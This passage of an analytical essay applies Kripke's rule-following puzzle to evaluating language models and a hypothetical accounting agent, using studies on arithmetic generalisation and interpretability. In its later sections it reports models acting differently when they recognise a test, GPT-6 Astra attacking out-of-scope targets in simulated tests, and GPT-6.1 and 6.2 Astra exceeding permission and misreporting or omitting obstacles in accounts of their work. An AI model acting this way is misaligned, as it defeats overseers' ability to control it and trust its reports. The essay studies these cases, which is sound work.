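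This assumes that a single test in the band where a rival reading departs from the intended one is enough to detect it. Ten ordinary bills of assorted sizes would miss a rival that went wrong only for bills in a foreign currency, or bills dated 29 February. Rivals like quus would be easier to catch because they stay wrong above their threshold, so a single bill in the top band would expose them all. The auditor should therefore think about which misreadings are likely before she chooses her tests, since an agent is much more likely to ignore credit notes than to have a secret threshold at seven million dollars.

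None of these tests touches a rival that departs from addition only for out-of-reach numbers.

### Training as a finite history

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to how developers evaluate language models. In their version, a model's training data replace the speaker's past sums. Even if the model does well on those data, many rules fit its record, and a benchmark of new examples only makes that finite record a little longer.

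They consider several replies. One is that training gives the model a disposition to add, but then we can ask how anyone knows it is not a disposition to quadd. Another is that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure, but this doesn't show that a particular transformer has learned a particular procedure. They argue that Kripke's own appeal to the community helps people more than models, because other speakers go on correcting a person, while a model in a test faces only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases".

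Another reply comes from learning theory. If we ignore slips, the auditor could assume that the agent is adding, and drop that assumption only if it gives a wrong total. She would change her mind at most once. If she tested forever and covered every case within reach, she would eventually settle on the right answer about every rival within reach, though she could never be sure that she had. Barman and colleagues object that such methods assume that words keep the same meaning as the sample grows, which the sceptic disputes. This objection troubles a primitivist less, since she already believes that there is a fact about what the agent means. Her problem is that she has to stop testing at some point.

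Barman and colleagues propose that evaluators test two capacities directly. *Abstraction* is the ability to form a general rule by replacing particular numbers with variables. *Recursion* is the ability to apply a rule repeatedly to its own output, as in adding two numbers column by column.

### Sums longer than the training sums

In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned small language models on 50,000 sums each, using numbers up to a fixed length, and then tried them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. Some of their results were:

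| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with extra encoding of each number's value | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
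| Qwen3-0.6B, with a label for each digit's column | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

In another test, Llama-3.1-70B had to say whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive, using a prompt with a rule to follow: assume they are, read from left to right, and change the answer at the first counterexample. The rule improved accuracy on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. Training small models on the intermediate steps of the same task only delayed the collapse to longer sequences.

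### Forming a rule and applying it

The main experiments use ten openly available models, from 135 million to 70 billion parameters. For the test of abstraction, Barman and colleagues took 214 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and wrote a partner for each with a different story and quantities. In one pair, the formula (a − b − c) × d solves both problems. In the first, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the second, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, uses 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each.

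Each model solved the partner problem directly, wrote a formula for the original problem, and applied that formula to the partner's quantities. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored almost the same when solving the partner problems directly, at 91.6 and 90.2 per cent. When they had to apply their own formulas, Qwen3-32B scored 86.9 per cent and Qwen3-8B scored 72.0, a difference of about 15 points that did not appear in ordinary test scores.

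Scores were much worse when the problems used larger numbers. When the largest number in each problem had 13 digits, Qwen3-32B fell to 43.5 per cent and Qwen3-8B to 30.4. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent, although it still wrote the right formula more than 85 per cent of the time.

On 190 addition and subtraction problems from a similar collection, ASDiv, Qwen3-8B gave the right number 90.0 per cent of the time but the right formula only 64.7 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.9 and 56.8 per cent. These gaps may overstate the difference, because a formula had to match the expected one exactly, so an equivalent formula written another way could count as wrong. After seeing five worked examples, several of the smallest models gave the right formula more often than the right number.

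The results for recursion are odder. The prompt explained how to add two numbers one column at a time, and the model had to record every step, then give the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but recorded the steps correctly in only 24 of those 90. For 55,900 + 40,560, it recorded steps that end in 100,000, then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its recorded steps.

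So the model was reaching the sum by some other route. It had not carried out the instruction to apply the rule it was given, and an auditor who checked only the totals would never have noticed. The same thing happened in geometry. Given an explicit test for whether, say, three points lie on a line, OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4 per cent of 500 yes-or-no questions correctly but gave a sound derivation for only 17.6 per cent. (Guessing would get about half of them right.)

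### A different rule, or the right rule badly executed

Barman and colleagues reason that a system that has learned the rule for addition should keep adding correctly beyond its training range, or at worst lose accuracy gradually as its memory or precision runs short. They take a sudden collapse as a sign that the system learned regularities that hold only within that range, much as quus matches addition only for numbers below 57.

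This runs into Kripke's error problem. As with the bookkeeper who forgets to carry, we can't tell from a model's wrong answer to a 17-digit sum alone whether the model added incorrectly or followed another rule.

Some of the decline comes from having more digits to get wrong. Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of five-digit sums right. If its slips are equally likely in every column, it should get 0.9⁷ of 35-digit sums right, or about 48 per cent. It got 39 per cent, so a constant rate of slips would explain most of the fall without a different rule. Llama-3.1-70B got 82 per cent of five-digit sums right, so the same calculation predicts 25 per cent for 35-digit sums. It got none right, so something else went wrong there.

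The accuracy of the small fine-tuned models does drop sharply just past their training range. A constant rate of slips would leave Llama-3.2-1B at around 90 per cent there, but it scored 0.1 per cent. Something must change at the boundary, but it need not be the rule. Labelling each digit's column raised Qwen3-0.6B from zero to 72.9 per cent just past the boundary, although the labels contain no instructions for adding or carrying. Apparently, much of the difficulty was in lining up the digits. If a bookkeeper works on squared paper 20 columns wide and gets longer sums wrong, we don't conclude that she means a different function by "plus". Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer sums test both whether a model can represent long numbers and whether it can apply the procedure to them, and that their experiments do not fully separate the two.

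The shape of the decline is weak evidence either way. The accounting software that wraps round fails suddenly, although its programmers intended addition. A rival reading could differ from addition gradually, in one per cent of seven-digit sums, five per cent of eight-digit sums, and so on.

The GSM8K results suggest that some errors come from bad execution. Qwen3-32B wrote the right formula for 191 of the 214 problems. Using the same formulas, it got 181 of those 191 right with the ordinary quantities but only 90 with the 13-digit ones. It did about equally badly when the researchers gave it the same 13-digit quantities without asking for a formula. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B seemed to know how to do each step but lose track when combining them. It performed single operations correctly 99.6 per cent of the time, but got only 27.5 per cent of problems right when it had to combine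 up to five operations and give just the answer.

A sceptic can rightly reply that the minus sign in a formula is one more symbol with a finite history of use, so writing (a − b − c) × d does not settle which reading a model has. The same objection applies to the proposal to test abstraction. Such tests give an auditor another useful kind of evidence, but a model could pass them all and still have a rival reading.

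The auditor has to estimate how often an agent that means addition would get a given sum wrong. Consider an agent that passes in six bands, then gets a bill in the seventh wrong. If an agent that means addition errs 2 per cent of the time, this failure raises the probability that the agent follows a rival rule, one that departs from addition in the seventh band, from about 1 per cent to 35 per cent. A second, independent failure raises it to 96 per cent. But if bills of that size are so hard that an agent that means addition would get 90 per cent of them wrong, the probability after two failures is 1.3 per cent.

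Unlike someone who reduces meaning to dispositions, a primitivist can appeal to meaning when she says which answers are slips. She can compare the hypothesis that the model means addition but sometimes slips with the hypothesis that it means a rival function, and ask which makes the evidence more probable. She still needs to know how often the model slips, and two kinds of observation can help her estimate that.

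One is whether the errors go away when the system has more time or better tools. OpenAI measured GPT-6.1 Terra on prompts that it had designed to induce errors. As Help Net Security reports, the model made errors on 16.7 per cent of them at its low reasoning setting and on 4.3 per cent at its maximum. More effort reduces slips, but an agent that meant quus would just answer 5 more carefully. The other is whether the errors form a pattern. A rival reading predicts a particular wrong answer, the same one each time, whereas slips tend to scatter. (Not always, as the bookkeeper who never carries shows.)

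These considerations also limit what the ten models' scores can show about current systems. The models are small or fairly old, they had no calculator, and the Qwen models ran with extended reasoning switched off. An accounting agent would normally use a spreadsheet for the arithmetic, so it would get 13-digit sums right. The doubts about how it reads the instruction would then be about which rows it includes.

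### Models that can recognise a test

All this assumes that the agent treats a test bill as it treats any other. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, examines what happens if it may not. The paper is about alignment, that is, whether a model behaves as intended in every situation and not only in those that someone has examined. But its definitions work just as well for readings of an instruction:

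- An *evaluation regime* is a finite testing procedure, which lets the evaluator observe only some of the possible exchanges with a model.
- Two hypotheses about the model are *indistinguishable* under a regime if they give the same probabilities to everything the evaluator could observe.
- A hypothesis is *verifiable* under a regime if no other hypothesis is indistinguishable from it.

This is a demanding sense of "verifiable", which statisticians would call identifiability. After testing nine bands, the auditor is 98.9 per cent confident that the agent adds. Addition is still not verifiable in this sense, because a rival rule that first departs from addition in the tenth band predicts the same results in the first nine.

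The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of exchanges, that the model's behaviour may depend on a signal correlated with being tested, and that two hypotheses agree on all the observed exchanges but differ on others. It follows that no test within the regime can tell the two hypotheses apart.

The proof is short because assuming that two hypotheses coincide wherever the evaluator looks already assumes most of the conclusion. The theorem would hold without the signal, but the signal matters a great deal in practice. A model that responds to it can treat the same invoice one way in a test and another way at work, and adding more invoices to a recognisable test would not reveal this.

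Santos-Grueiro illustrates the point with a simulated grid that contains lava. One agent always avoids the lava. A second avoids it where there are plenty of guardrails, but takes short cuts elsewhere. The tests always included guardrails, and across 100,000 runs each agent failed about 0.01 per cent of the time. In a setting where guardrails appeared only half the time, the first agent failed 0.02 per cent of the time and the second 48 per cent. To show that a language model can also behave differently under evaluation, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to give one label when its prompt announced an evaluation and a different label when it did not.

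The paper also gives a limit on how far behaviour in tests can differ from behaviour at work:

> V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the most the setting can change the probability of any response or set of responses. I measures how much the agent's surroundings reveal about whether it is in a test. If I is 0.02 (in units based on natural logarithms), V cannot exceed 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If the surroundings reveal nothing, the agent must behave the same way in both settings.

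So the auditor has good reason to mix her test invoices in with the day's ordinary ones. Unfortunately, this works worst for the cases she most wants to test. If the company has never had a bill for $50 million, getting one is a strong hint that it's a test.

Santos-Grueiro notes that the result would not apply if models were too simple to respond to such signals. Good behaviour within a regime does not prove how a model will behave outside it, but this does not make testing useless or benchmarks invalid, or imply that a well-behaved model is deceiving anyone. Santos-Grueiro recommends also looking at the model's internal states to narrow the possibilities further.

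Two recent tests show how much a model's tendency to stay within its authorised scope depends on the conditions it is tested in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the opposite order in simulated cyberattack scenarios. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may well be correct, but someone who had seen only OpenAI's would have been badly wrong about how GPT-6 Astra behaves in the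 Institute's scenarios.

### Endless tests

The limit that Santos-Grueiro describes comes from having finitely many tests. The limit that worries some primitivists does not.

An auditor with unlimited time could give the agent every batch of invoices it can process, in every possible setting, and repeat each test as often as she liked. The theorem would no longer apply, because there would be no unobserved exchanges left in which two hypotheses could diverge. She would have detected the million-dollar rival, the 29 February rival and the agent that behaves well only in tests.

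She still could not distinguish addition from a rival that differs only for numbers the agent lacks the memory to process, since the agent has no behaviour there for her to observe. If the agent also had endless memory, it could process any number, and her tests would distinguish addition from every rival *function*, leaving slips aside. But someone who denies that meaning supervenes on physical facts thinks that two agents could behave identically in all these tests even though only one of them meant addition. The other might mean nothing, or might mean quus and make a "mistake" every time quus and addition differ.

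Santos-Grueiro's definitions can express this if we let a hypothesis specify what the agent means as well as how it behaves. Two hypotheses with the same behaviour and different meanings are then indistinguishable under every regime, including an infinite one, and we don't need a theorem about finite tests to show this.

The two problems are not equally bad for an auditor. More and better tests steadily reduce the chance that an untested case will surprise her, as the size bands show, but they cannot separate hypotheses that share all their predictions. Evidence about finite tests therefore does not support primitivism. When a model passes a benchmark and then fails on longer sums, this shows that the benchmark was too narrow. Because further behaviour revealed the failure, it does not show that meaning goes beyond behaviour.

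### Misunderstanding and disregard

So far we have assumed that the agent is trying to do what it takes the instruction to mean, but it might not be. Suppose the company tells it to add up the invoices without paying any of them, and it pays one. It may have thought that "pay" covered bank transfers but not the company credit card. It may have understood the instruction and paid anyway, perhaps because the full invoice appeared on the supplier's website only after payment. Or it may have been trying to save the invoice and clicked the wrong button.

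Only the agent that took "pay" too narrowly has misunderstood the instruction. An agent that disregards an instruction must have understood it at least well enough to recognise that it was disobeying. So if verification means establishing that a model understands its specification as intended, an agent that knowingly disobeys by paying the bill would pass. The company would need to establish separately whether the agent will do as it is told.

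A decision OpenAI announced in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell these apart from outside. The company shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain said it also fell short in how it told users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions.

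Going ahead without permission could reflect either misreading or disregard. When a user asks a model to finish a project, it might misread the request as permission for whatever finishing requires, or it might recognise the limit on what the user authorised and go past it. The inaccurate accounts count somewhat in favour of disregard, since an agent that believes it has permission has less reason to hide what it did. But a model can also misreport its actions because it has lost track of them.

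OpenAI's statements about training do not settle the matter either. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within the permitted scope. Training that rewards persistence might make a model give less weight to limits. It might also change which actions the model interprets "finish the job" as allowing. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

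The UK institute's tests provide better evidence of disregard, though they used the earlier GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then did it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. If the model thinks an action is out of scope but harmless, it has understood the limit and set it aside. The other reason sounds more like a reading of the instruction as allowing everything it doesn't rule out. But in some of the tests, the model attacked unlisted targets even though the instruction explicitly put anything unlisted out of scope.

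Even this is not conclusive. The institute noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced it. A model that believed the targets were imaginary might have taken the limits as part of a game rather than as real restrictions. It would then have misunderstood the situation more than the words. The inference also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what led it to act.

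Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performs much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. It also shows more signs of recognising when it is being evaluated, which by Santos-Grueiro's argument makes good results in recognisable tests less informative.

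Leaving obstacles out of a report raises the same question of interpretation. Suppose the accounting agent cannot open three of the invoices and reports a total without mentioning them. It may take "the total" to mean the total of the invoices it could read, or it may know that the company wants all of them included and prefer to look as if it had finished.

The company can try to separate misunderstanding from disregard by varying the wording of the instruction and the pressure to break it independently. Here are invented results for two agents, showing how often each one pays a bill against instructions:

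| Test | Agent that misreads "pay" | Agent that disregards the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording; the job is easy to finish without paying | 30% | 1% |
| Original wording; the job is impossible to finish without paying | 30% | 30% |
| Wording that lists every form of payment; the job is easy | 1% | 1% |
| Wording that lists every form of payment; the job is impossible | 1% | 30% |

Clearer wording corrects an agent's misreading of an instruction but not its disregard for one. The company would then know whether to rewrite its instructions or take away the agent's access to the credit card.

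But the results in the right-hand column could also mean that the agent is following the ban as it understands it, with an exception for jobs it cannot otherwise finish. The company can add "even if you cannot finish the job" to the ban. If the agent still pays, it is much more likely to be disregarding the ban than obeying it on a very strained reading. But the company cannot rule out every such reading by adding more words, because any forbidden action complies with the instruction on *some* interpretation of it.

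## What internal structure and self-reports show

An auditor who has run out of useful ways to word the ban can look inside the model or ask it how it understands the ban. Engineers can record every number that a neural network computes, change any of them, and see how the output changes, whereas nobody can examine a bookkeeper's brain this way. Addition, the operation at issue in the plus and quus problem, is one of the tasks that researchers have examined most closely with these methods.

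### A network small enough to test completely

In modular addition, a sum starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add with a modulus of 113, so the correct answer to 70 + 60 is 17. Each number can be anything from 0 to 112, which makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

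The network trained on 30 per cent of the questions, or about 3,830. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on questions it had never seen rose to nearly 100 per cent. By then it was using a general method:

1. It turns each number into an angle. The number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* is some multiple of 1/113 of a full turn, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle.
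2. It combines the two angles, using the identity cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and a similar one for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. It does this for several values of *w*, adds up the scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees, and five more hours add 150. The total is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. Adding angles drops whole turns, just as modular addition drops multiples of the modulus.

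The network needs several values of *w* because a single small value barely separates the right answer from the numbers next to it. If each step were 1/113 of a turn, the right answer would score 1 and an answer that was one too high would score 0.998. The network mainly used five larger values, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times that size. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

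Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed the other 95 per cent. Other networks have since been found to work in a similar way. According to *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), networks frequently learn modular addition by placing numbers around a circle, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric identities in a model that works with images.

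There are only 12,769 questions, so anyone can test them all. Doing so rules out every rival function that gives a different answer to any of them, and it doesn't require looking inside the system. But it leaves two things open.

One unsettled question is what the function does with numbers the network cannot receive. The network has exactly 113 number symbols, so its record also fits a function that adds when both numbers are below 113 and gives 5 otherwise.

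The other is what the symbols stand for. If "1" stands for 2, "2" stands for 4, and so on, starting again from zero at 113, then the network's answer of "7" to "3" and "4" means that 6 + 8 = 14, which is also correct. Any multiplier from 1 to 112 works in the same way, so there are 112 ways of assigning numbers to the symbols on which the network never makes a mistake. Its internal structure does not favour any of them, since relabelling the symbols only changes the number we give to each hand's speed. The symbol "5" stands for 5 because the researchers use it that way. A language model gives an interpreter much more evidence, because "5" also appears there in text about five apples or five o'clock.

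Looking inside a network shows whether it has a method or has only memorised answers. This network answered its 3,830 training questions correctly both early in training, when it had only memorised the answers, and later, when it had a method, so a test using only those questions could not have told the two stages apart. Someone who had found the rotating hands in the later network could have predicted that it would also get the other 8,939 questions right.

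### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies how three models add two numbers below 100. Of the 10,000 such sums, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that all three models represent a number as a point on a kind of spiral. Part of it is a straight line that tracks the number's size, and the rest is a set of circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit. In GPT-J, some components copy the spirals for the two numbers to the end of the prompt, the middle layers build the spiral for the sum, and the later layers turn that spiral into an answer.

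They tested this with activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum and saved its internal state for the first number. Then they changed the first number, put the saved state back in, and measured how far the score of the original answer recovered. It rose by 8.34 points at the best layer, and by 7.21 when they replaced the saved state with a point calculated from their spiral formula. So the formula captures most of what GPT-J uses, but they could not isolate the step in which it combines the two spirals, and they only suppose that it uses the trigonometric identities.

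Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already examined two of the same models, along with two versions of Llama 3, and reached a different conclusion, that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". When Llama3-8B works out 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, others respond to other patterns, and each makes 158 slightly more likely. They assigned 91 per cent of the most important neurons to a recognisable type of heuristic. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that fitted that type fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent.

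The two accounts are more similar than they sound. A neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 8 is a heuristic on one account and part of a dial on the other. Nikankin and colleagues think such periodic patterns are part of the mechanism, but not all of it.

The difference matters more for untested sums. We can't infer from a neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 how the model handles answers near 4,000, whereas a dial for the last digit could in principle work for numbers of any size. But neither account shows whether a model means addition. People also use shortcuts, such as adding 99 by adding 100 and subtracting one, and nobody concludes that they mean something else by "plus".

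Kantamneni and Tegmark also found something a little like Kripke's threshold. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, and they infer that it represents three-digit numbers differently. Tests on numbers below 100 would not have revealed this. An auditor should therefore test GPT-J around 100, although the change does not mean that the model follows a quus-like rule. In Llama3.1-8B, the place to test is around 1,000, where the model stops reading each number as a single token.

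### From a mechanism to untested cases

Imagine two accounting agents that have always handled credit notes correctly. One has a single component that recognises a negative amount and subtracts it, whoever sent the bill. The other has learned separately what to do with each supplier's credit notes. If the company takes on a new supplier, the first agent will probably handle that supplier's credit notes correctly, but there is no particular reason to expect the second to.

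The philosopher Martin Davies would say that only the first agent has *tacit knowledge* of the rule for credit notes. For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if one internal cause produces all the answers that fall under it, even though no part of the system contains an explicit statement of the rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) applies this idea to language models and uses it to answer W. V. Quine, who asked in 1970 how anyone could tell which of the many rules that fit a speaker's behaviour actually guides it. If an engineer disables the first agent's component, the agent's treatment of every credit note will be disrupted, whereas disabling one of the second agent's routes will affect only one supplier.

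Budding's main evidence is a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit also changed the model's answers to differently worded questions, and usually left unrelated answers unchanged. We would expect this if all the answers about the tower's location had a single cause. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, partly because another team found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the original method may not have located the fact. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the edit seems to work in only one direction, since the edited model does not name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome.

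A known mechanism can be worth several tests. The auditor who tested bills in six of her ten size bands still gave a rival reading a probability of 4.3 per cent. Suppose she now traces how the agent handled those bills and finds no component that responds to the size of an amount. If she had an 80 per cent chance of this finding with an agent that adds, and a 10 per cent chance with one that follows a rival rule in a higher band, then:

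> Probability of a rival = (0.04 × 0.1) / (0.90 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.1) = 0.6%

That is lower than the 1.1 per cent she would have reached by testing three more bands. But a component that stays inactive until a very large bill arrives is easy to miss. If she had a 40 per cent chance of missing such a component, the probability of a rival falls only to 2.2 per cent.

For numbers too large for the agent to process, she can say that it would still add them if someone gave it more memory and changed nothing else. Kripke would reply that the function a mechanism computes depends on which of its outputs count as malfunctions.

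This worry affects actual research, because the studies of addition had to decide what counted as a malfunction before they started. Both teams patched the models only on sums the models got right. This was a sensible way to reduce noise, but it means they discovered only how GPT-J produces correct answers. GPT-J got 1,950 of the 10,000 sums wrong. If we treated those answers as part of the function it computes, we would be looking for a different mechanism. Similarly, the change in the modular network's answers when most of its frequencies were removed counts as an improvement only if the network was supposed to be adding.

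A primitivist can accept this, because she does not claim that the mechanism makes it true that the model means addition. She can treat the claim that it means addition as a hypothesis and ask whether the wrong answers look like slips. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right and 50 wrong answers from Llama3-8B. On average, the heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less support when the model got it wrong, and a shortage of relevant heuristics did not explain the errors. This is weak evidence that the errors were slips, since a model following a different rule would more likely have mechanisms that favour a different answer. The primitivist still needs a linking law to infer what the model means from its mechanism.

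### One network, many explanations

All this assumes that researchers can find out what a network's mechanism is. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list the possible explanations. One network computed "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build this from simpler steps. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

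A network with two hidden layers of three neurons had 85 different parts that could each do the whole job alone. Each part had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logical steps, which gives more than 45,000 explanations for the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of such explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Researchers also started from two particular algorithms and looked for places where the first network might be carrying them out. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

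The network computes exclusive or under all of these explanations, which differ only about how it does so. A bookkeeper who adds in columns and one who uses an abacus both mean addition, so the result does not show that what a system means is indeterminate. The result is more of a problem for prediction. This network has only four possible inputs, so once they have been tested there is nothing left to predict. In a larger system, explanations that fit every tested case might lead to different predictions about the next one.

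*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) has a more general result about *causal abstraction*, a popular standard for deciding whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The researcher looks for a map between the network's internal states and the algorithm's steps. The algorithm fits if changing a step always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching state in the network.

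Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The most important of the proof's technical assumptions is that the network's internal states never lose information about the input. A powerful enough map can then achieve a perfect fit by carrying out the algorithm itself. It recovers the input from the network's state, computes what the algorithm would do, and selects a new state that leads to the required answer.

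In one experiment, the task was to finish sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". With complicated maps, an algorithm for this task perfectly fitted language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It could also fit two small trained models that had failed to learn the task.

The theorem does not answer Kripke's sceptic. An algorithm could first check whether either number is at least N, a number too large for the agent to take in, and add them if not. It would give the right sum for every pair of numbers the agent can take in, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer plain addition to this algorithm.

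Researchers can narrow the field by adding assumptions:

- **Simple maps.** The theorem no longer applies if the map must be linear, which roughly means that it can rotate the network's states but not bend them. With linear maps, the mango algorithm came close to a perfect fit only in a fully trained model. But nobody has shown that networks store everything linearly, and Kantamneni and Tegmark take their spiral as evidence that they do not.
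- **Small explanations.** A researcher can prefer the explanation that uses the fewest parts. Méloux and colleagues found that this did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.
- **Complete explanations.** An explanation should account for all of the network's states, and if it leaves a component out, the researcher should show that the component makes no difference.
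- **More tasks.** Networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions.

None of these guarantees a unique explanation. How much that matters depends partly on how finely we distinguish mechanisms. Networks trained with different settings learn different circuits for modular addition, such as the "Clock" described above and another that researchers call the "Pizza." *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single, more abstract algorithm covers them. An auditor may not need to know which circuit her agent has if all the possible circuits treat new invoices the same way.

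The assumptions also do little to rule out the algorithm that checks for N. A researcher tests a step by swapping in the value it takes for another input, but the check gives the same result for every input within reach, so the swap changes nothing. She can reject the algorithm only on grounds of simplicity, because the check makes no difference for those inputs.

### From mechanisms to thoughts

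We could not learn what the agent believes or wants just from a correct account of its circuits. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew which proposition the system represents, we would still need to know whether it is a belief, a goal or just a supposition.

He proposes that researchers try to build *thought loggers*, which would take the facts about a system's computations and surroundings and list its most important attitudes as they change. For the accounting agent, part of a log might look like this:

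> Goal: report the total of this month's invoices
>
> Judgement (70% confident): credit notes are not invoices
>
> Judgement (95% confident): the company has forbidden me to pay anything
>
> Goal: pay the invoice from the stationery supplier

With a reliable log, the auditor could see that the agent has misread "invoices" but has understood the ban on payments and is about to break it. Her tests could distinguish the misreading from the knowing violation only with difficulty.

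To write such a log, researchers need a theory of which computational states go with which attitudes. Chalmers says that we have no complete theory, but that existing ones mostly rely on two principles. The first is that a state represents what it carries information about, so a neuron that responds to edges represents edges. The second is that a state represents whatever the system uses it to deal with. The evidence is better when a state satisfies both. For example, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and learned to read the position of the pieces from its internal states. When they altered those states to replace a black piece with a white one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

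GPT-J's spiral also satisfies both principles, because it varies with the number in the prompt and GPT-J uses it to produce the answer. But this does not establish that GPT-J represents addition. Chalmers himself says that information works less well for abstract concepts such as addition, and that theories based on use often leave the content indeterminate. For numbers within the agent's reach, a state that tracks the sum of two numbers also tracks their quus-N value. The agent uses that state in the same way on either reading, so a person who writes "add" in the log is choosing the simpler word.

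Primitivists could still use a thought logger. A theory that says which states go with which attitudes need not reduce the attitudes to the states, so a primitivist can treat it as a set of linking laws. But Chalmers also wants the logs to cover systems that may not have minds. In his broad sense of "goal", a thermostat has the goal of reaching 70 degrees. This lets researchers proceed without first settling whether AI systems have minds, but a log entry would therefore not show that the agent means anything in the primitivist's sense.

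### Asking the model

It would be much easier to ask the agent what it takes "add up the invoices" to mean. This usually works well with people, and a primitivist has a particular reason to value it, since she thinks people know what they mean without having to infer it from their own behaviour.

Even people's reports about their *method* are a poor guide. As Budding notes, Noam Chomsky held that speakers follow rules of grammar they cannot state. A bookkeeper might also say that she carries the one when she in fact remembers the answer. She would be wrong about her own psychology, but that would not show that she means something odd by "plus".

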